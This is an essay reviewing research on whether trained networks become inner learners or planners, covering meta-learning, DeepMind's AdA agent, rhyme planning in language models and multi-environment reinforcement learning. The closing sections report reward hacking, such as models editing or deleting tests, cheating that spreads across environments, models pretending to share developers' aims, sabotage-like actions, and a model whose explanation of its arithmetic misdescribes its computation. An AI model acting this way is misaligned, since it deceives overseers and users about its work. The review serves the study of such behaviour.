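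Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge. Karpathy answered that pre-training does both, since a model picks up facts and also develops circuits for things like in-context learning. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts when they face something unusual. This is close to Byrnes's worry about the textbook, but Karpathy concludes instead that researchers should look for ways to remove knowledge while keeping the problem-solving ability.

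Patel also compared how much a model stores per token. Llama 3's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, about 35 million times more. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model calculates the 320 kilobytes from the tokens and its own weights, so most of them are not new information. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something a person read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

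Amodei told Patel that pre-training lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. He placed pre-training there because models need trillions of tokens, more than any person ever sees, and begin with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions wired to particular inputs and outputs.

Sutskever told Patel that he doesn't think pre-training has a human analogue. Patel suggested two candidates, the first 15 or so years of life and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever said pre-training is meant to play both roles but differs from each. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a model has and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

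Sutskever also thinks evolution may have supplied something that pre-training does not. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions contribute to a person's value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known, and that evolution built in part of that function. In the kind of reinforcement learning he described, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any score.

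These are informal remarks by people who build such systems, not measurements. But if pre-training does combine the roles of evolution and childhood, a language model's weights correspond partly to a genome and partly to what a person has learned. Comparing a human life to a context window could then provide evidence that training produces in-context learners, and comparing it to a training run could also help explain how those models acquire their knowledge and values.

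### An inner learner within one life

An animal's lifetime can correspond to a training run and still produce an inner learner. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, works as a meta-learning system. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* summarizes the idea as one learning algorithm giving rise to another, more efficient one. In this account, dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, adjusts the connections in the prefrontal network. The network then develops a second way of learning that uses the network's representation of the task's structure.

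For example, a child who has played dozens of card games might pick up a new one within a few hands. Slow changes to her neural connections over the years would be the outer loop, and keeping track of what works in the new game would be the inner loop. If the proposal is right, then in humans a reward-driven process produces a learner inside the system it trains, whatever evolution corresponds to.

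The evidence supports that conclusion only indirectly. Researchers have found that the prefrontal cortex encodes recent actions and the rewards that followed, but a simple running tally would need the same information. A learner of this kind also need not search or have its own objective. Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual tasks. In his opinion, it mostly trains movements, such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

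Byrnes accepts that people learn ways of learning, such as study techniques, but thinks a student who uses one still relies on the brain's ordinary learning to remember the material. If Byrnes is right, the inner loop in humans depends on the outer loop still running, whereas a language model can answer questions with its weights frozen.

### Childhood and frozen weights

A brain also changes by growing. Karpathy gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, and suggested that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. If a lifetime matches an episode, the zebra's running corresponds to a skill stored in the weights. But a network's weights are complete when an episode starts, whereas an animal's genome keeps directing its development for years.

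Some abilities develop properly only if the right experience comes at the right age, during what biologists call a critical period. If a baby's cataract is removed only years later, the eye may never see well, whereas an adult who waits as long for surgery usually recovers good sight. A frozen network has no comparable period, because its inputs never change its weights.

A training run resembles an animal lifetime more closely. Developers commonly shrink the steps of gradient descent as training goes on, so later examples change the weights less. But they usually apply this schedule to the whole network, while different parts of a brain lose flexibility at different ages. Animals can also still learn as adults, whereas developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it.

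Childhood has a partial counterpart within episodes. Lange and Sprekeler's agents searched early and used what they found later, and Kozielska and Weissing's simulated individuals learned at the start of life. A period of early exploration can therefore develop because early discoveries are useful for longer, but this doesn't explain why a brain would later lose the ability to change.

Byrnes illustrates the difference lifelong learning makes with an AI that expects higher prices to reduce demand, then finds that many studies report no job losses from minimum wages. The AI works out a more careful view and builds on it afterwards. If it learned as people do, it would do this in the same way during training and after release. A language model would reconcile the two ideas by gradient descent during training, but after release it would have to do so in its context window, and would lose the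 result when the window closed. Byrnes calls this solving the same problem twice, and he expected developers to avoid it by letting gradient descent continue while people use the model.

### Models that keep learning

Five years later, that had not become the normal way to run a language model. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was working on continual learning, in which a single model learns on the job, and that he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But he thought broad training and in-context learning might be enough without it. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because a company's code is a written record that a model can read. He wasn't sure how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that by reading the code into its context, a model gets what a programmer might need six months on the job to learn.

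The simplest way to let a model learn for longer is to lengthen its context. If a context window is compared to a lifetime, this gives the model a longer life. Patel said that people notice models getting worse when the context is very long. Amodei suggested that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Lange and Sprekeler's agents also did worse when their lives were longer than those they had trained on.

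A program can also save notes from one session and give them to the model in the next. If an assistant reads its own notes, the sessions resemble one long lifetime, with the notes making up for poor memory. If many copies of the model read them, the notes act more like culture, which in Pope's account let human knowledge outlast each person. Saved notes could therefore let an inner learner's progress accumulate outside the weights. The resulting jump in ability should be smaller than the human one, because the weights already hold most of what earlier training discovered.

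Whether several sessions count as one episode also depends on how the developer scores them. Suppose a model handles ten sessions in a row for the same customer. If training rewards each session separately, the model gains nothing in the first session by writing notes that will help in the tenth. If training rewards the total, the ten sessions form one episode and writing good notes is worth learning, just as longer lives made searching worthwhile in Lange and Sprekeler's maze.

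In test-time training, a model's weights change while it is in use, based on the input it receives. If engineers choose the update rule, this is continued training, which strengthens the comparison between a lifetime and a training run. If an outer training loop has shaped the initial weights so that a few updates work well, the model resembles an animal whose genome prepares it to learn.

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning takes the second approach. Pope notes that it used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop, but that later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation. The outer loop had apparently found features that already suited the new tasks, so the network had little left to learn. So a network that can learn during use may still owe most of its success to what it started with.

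Researchers can distinguish an inner learner from continued training by switching off the weight updates partway through a task. Any improvement that continues comes from an inner learner working in the model's memory. Severe amnesia is the nearest human equivalent. Many patients can follow a conversation or work through a puzzle and remember none of it an hour later, so some human reasoning seems to need little lasting change in the brain. But they can't learn a new job this way, and developers of continual learning are trying to reproduce that ability.

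## Agents and language models trained in very many environments

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA on far more tasks than any of the networks described so far. AdA can learn from one attempt at a task to the next, but it forgets everything from those attempts once it moves on to a new task.

### A simulated world with billions of tasks

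The agent AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world. A task consists of a landscape, some objects, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. AdA always receives a description of its goal, but some of the rules can be hidden, so it has to discover them by trying things. XLand can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

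A trial is one attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds. Each training episode consisted of one to six trials at the same task. AdA kept its memory between trials and lost it when the episode ended.

The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of them. Unlike Lange and Sprekeler's agents, it kept improving in lives longer than those it had trained on, with 13 trials instead of at most six. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players did, although the players complained of lag. Humans could solve one of these tasks that AdA couldn't, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even 10⁴⁰ tasks can leave out a kind of problem.

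AdA clearly learns within its lifetime, but the evidence that it plans is weaker. When it had to find out which objects to combine, it tried different pairs until one worked, and in later trials it went straight to the right objects. The team calls this "hypothesis-driven exploration", but remembering which pairs had failed would be enough to produce it. The training method also required the network to predict rewards up to four steps ahead, so if AdA does look ahead, its designers supplied part of that ability.

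### Which ingredients mattered

The team changed several parts of the training to see how each affected adaptation.

| What the team varied | Range | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks available for training | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for a larger network |
| Length of memory | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, especially when AdA had many trials |
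| Size of the transformer | 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger networks did better, especially with many trials |
| Type of memory | With or without attention | A recurrent network without attention did not adapt |
| Choice of training tasks | Random, or near the limit of AdA's ability | Choosing tasks near the limit worked much better |

More variety helped, as Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts. Both pools are far larger than the ones at which the regression transformers stopped memorizing, so the comparison shows that variety still helps at this scale but not how much variety adaptation requires. The larger network gained more from the bigger pool, which also agrees with the regression experiments.

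The 25 billion tasks are also less varied than the number suggests, because they combine 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. AdA's main training run lasted 100 billion steps, and the shortest trial takes 75 steps, so AdA can have attempted at most about 5% of the tasks. It couldn't have memorized most of them, but it had time to play the same game many times in different landscapes.

Variety alone wasn't enough, since the network without attention failed on the same kinds of tasks. Each comparison also used only one random starting point. The team saw little difference between starting points in its own checks, but other researchers found large differences near the boundary between learning and not learning.

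### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models get a different kind of variety, from training text that covers almost everything people write about. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a poem by picking each rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes earlier.

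The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a single concept, and traced how these features influence one another. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, so the model had been choosing them to fit the rhyme it planned.

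In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and 70% of the lines ended with the added word. This is similar to editing the Sokoban network's stored routes, and the two candidate rhymes resemble that network's competing routes. But the researchers didn't identify anything that scores the candidates against an objective, so the experiment is good evidence of planning but weaker evidence of search in the strict sense.

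"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. It also estimates that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the examples it presents are the successes.

### How general the rhyme result is

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. Someone who writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may have Austin in mind from the start, but that doesn't affect the word "is".

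One test of whether language models plan ahead used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" over 80% of the time. Suppressing the largest model's "accountant" features made it choose "an" less often, so its choice depended on a word at least one step ahead.

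Rhymes were harder. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the original rhyme without interference. But the new second lines didn't lead towards the new rhyme any better than the old ones did. These models mostly began the second line without a plan, then used the first line's rhyme near the end.

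Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They showed each model the second line it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with about a billion weights or more.

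*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no such plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all of a model's activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a word's features at the line break made the model start the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin thinks this limits the 2025 finding but does not refute it, because the models and the tools for examining them were much smaller.

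The two results may be compatible, because Maar and colleagues could also steer the last word of the first line, which worked consistently, whereas Jacopin changed only the line break. If a small model looks back at the last word only when it needs a rhyme, steering that word would change the rhyme without any plan. Such a lookup doesn't explain why the words in between pointed towards the rhyme in Maar and colleagues' test, so some planning in small models remains possible.

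In most of these studies, larger models plan better. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), for instance, found that information about the coming rhyme is more concentrated at the line break in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. They expect it to appear in one kind of task at a time, instead of as a general planner that the model uses everywhere.

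They also point out that ordinary training on text may do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the correct text, which has "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may gain more from planning.

### Reinforcement learning in many environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that each generate unlimited problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers automatically. They trained four language models on sets of 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with the same training settings, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none of the models had trained on. Models trained on larger sets consistently did better. Because even one environment can supply unlimited problems, the amount of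 data can't explain the difference.

Training on all 400 environments also raised a model's average score on six other reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training used more than three times as much computation and raised the score by only 0.49 points. The model got only one try at each problem, so these experiments show that reasoning skills carry over but don't show that the model learned to explore.

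Results from environments where models use tools are similar. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and each addition helped less after the first 500. Part of this rise comes from training itself, since the 18.4% score was for an untrained model. *CUA-Gym* (2026) separated variety from quantity by giving one model 3,000 examples from 10 environments and another 3,000 from 80. The wider range helped modestly, and doubling the number of examples helped further. However, those models learned by imitating a stronger model, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

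### Learning over several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the length of the episode instead of the number of environments. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it wrote a note about what had gone wrong and what to try next, then started again with the note and a record of the attempt in its context. Training rewarded it for succeeding on later attempts as well as the first:

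score = success on attempt 1 + 0.6 × success on attempt 2 + 0.36 × success on attempt 3

The model stops as soon as it succeeds, so at most one term counts. (This leaves out a smaller discount for delay within each attempt.) The comparison model had the same number of attempts in training, but each attempt was a separate episode.

| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt | Ordinary training: within three | Linked attempts: first attempt | Linked attempts: within three |
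|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper, the model trained on linked attempts did worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt but far better within three attempts. By the formula, it scores about 0.60 and the ordinary model about 0.54. If only the first attempt counted, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.52, and training would discourage exploring. Lange and Sprekeler's gamble involves the same trade-off.

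Learning to adapt did not worsen AdA's performance on its first trial. One possible reason is that many of its training episodes had only one trial and it received information about which trial it was in, so it could learn when exploring would help.

Jiang and colleagues also trained their model on four kinds of household task in a text-based game and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. The test tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks, which included heating an object and placing a single object.

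Other experiments support the importance of the training objective. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models trained only on task rewards gained little or nothing from a separate period of exploration before the task, while models whose training also rewarded exploration could use it. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of interaction from varied tasks that require different strategies, and the models then adapted to entirely new tasks with their weights frozen.

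### Written search and internal search

Much of the adaptation in Jiang and colleagues' experiments happened through text. In Sokoban, the model succeeded 56.4% of the time with only its notes and 34.8% with only the record of its attempts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, chose its rhyme before it wrote anything.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search and an objective inside the system. Search inside a forward pass, a single run of the network to produce one token, clearly qualifies. Whether search written out as text qualifies depends on whether the system includes that text. If the system is only the network, the candidate answers lie outside it, in text that the network reads back. If the text is included, a model that lists ten flights and compares their prices is searching, just as a chess player who analyses a position on paper is. The second reading makes more sense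 for a model in use, because the network and the text produce the answer together.

Written search is easier to inspect, but what a model writes may not match what it computes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one.

The objective of a written search also usually comes from the request. The model that looked for the cheapest flight will look for the fastest if asked to. A stable mesa-objective would instead guide many different searches, whatever the request.

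### Whether reward-seeking carries over

AdA is similar because it receives a new goal with each task, and its skill at pursuing whatever goal it has carries over to new tasks. But AdA also receives its most recent reward as an input, and in training it got reward only when it met its goal. An agent trying to meet the stated goal would therefore have behaved the same way in training as one trying to get more reward. Researchers could distinguish the two by stating one goal and rewarding another.

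Language models provide more direct evidence of reward-seeking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, for instance by changing the tests that check its program. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in one simple environment also cheated on a standard set of programming problems, and less often on a harder set. They may have cheated less on the harder set only because cheating is more difficult there.

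The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, models that had seen examples of minor reward hacking found new ways to cheat in new environments. In the other, after models learned to cheat in a developer's coding environments, some pretended to share their developers' aims and some took actions that resembled sabotage.

Cheating can also carry over between tasks while the weights stay fixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text games that they could win by cheating. Models usually cheated more on harder games, and instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating without eliminating it. Models that kept their memory between games tended to cheat again once they had started. This might reflect a stable desire for a high score, but it could equally be a habit picked up in context, since the model can see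 from earlier games that cheating works.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the objective

A coding model that deletes a test its program fails may be seeking a high score or trying to make the user think that the program works. It may instead have learned to remove whatever reports an error, or it could even have interpreted the request as asking only for a clean set of results. If deleting tests earned reward throughout training, models of all four kinds would have scored equally well, as with the red doors in the maze example.

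An experiment could put the model in an environment where deleting a test lowers its score. A model that only removes errors would still delete the test, while one that seeks a high score would stop. But a model that wants to impress the user might also stop, if it expects the user to see the score. Each experiment can rule out some explanations but leaves others, so agreement across many environments makes a stable objective more plausible without establishing it. The cheating could also have a different cause in each environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models in simple grid worlds, concludes that cheating follows from training capable models on imperfect measures of what designers want. If that is right, models may cheat in many environments simply because imperfect measures are common.

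Better evidence would come from finding a representation of the objective inside the network and showing that editing it changes what the model pursues in many environments at once. This is harder than finding a planned rhyme, because a rhyme is a single word that researchers can trace backwards from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a broader action, such as the decision to make a particular suggestion, but they didn't try this.

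### What changes along with variety

The models that plan best differ from the others in more ways than how varied their training was. Hanna and Ameisen compared models of different sizes from one family, so their trend shows the effect of size, or of whatever else changes with it, rather than the effect of varied training. AdA needed attention, a long memory and careful selection of tasks, as well as a large pool of tasks.

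Adding training environments also makes it more likely that some of them resemble the test environments. Zeng and colleagues drew their 50 test environments at random from the same collection as the training environments. A model trained on 256 environments is more likely to have seen something close to a test environment than a model trained on four, even if neither has learned a general method. Measuring how similar each test environment is to its nearest training environment would help to separate the effect of this similarity from that of a general method.

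Human text is the hardest factor to separate. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B completed 91.9% of the simplest household tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, because it had learned about kitchens and instructions from its training text. That text probably also included explanations of how to solve Sokoban puzzles and stories about people who cheat. Reinforcement learning may mainly have taught such a model when to use abilities it already had.

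AdA avoids this problem because it learned in XLand, although for its first four billion steps it imitated a smaller agent with the same kind of training. This makes it the best of these cases for judging what varied tasks can produce without human text. It is also the case with the least evidence of planning, because the team studied its behaviour and not the computation behind it.
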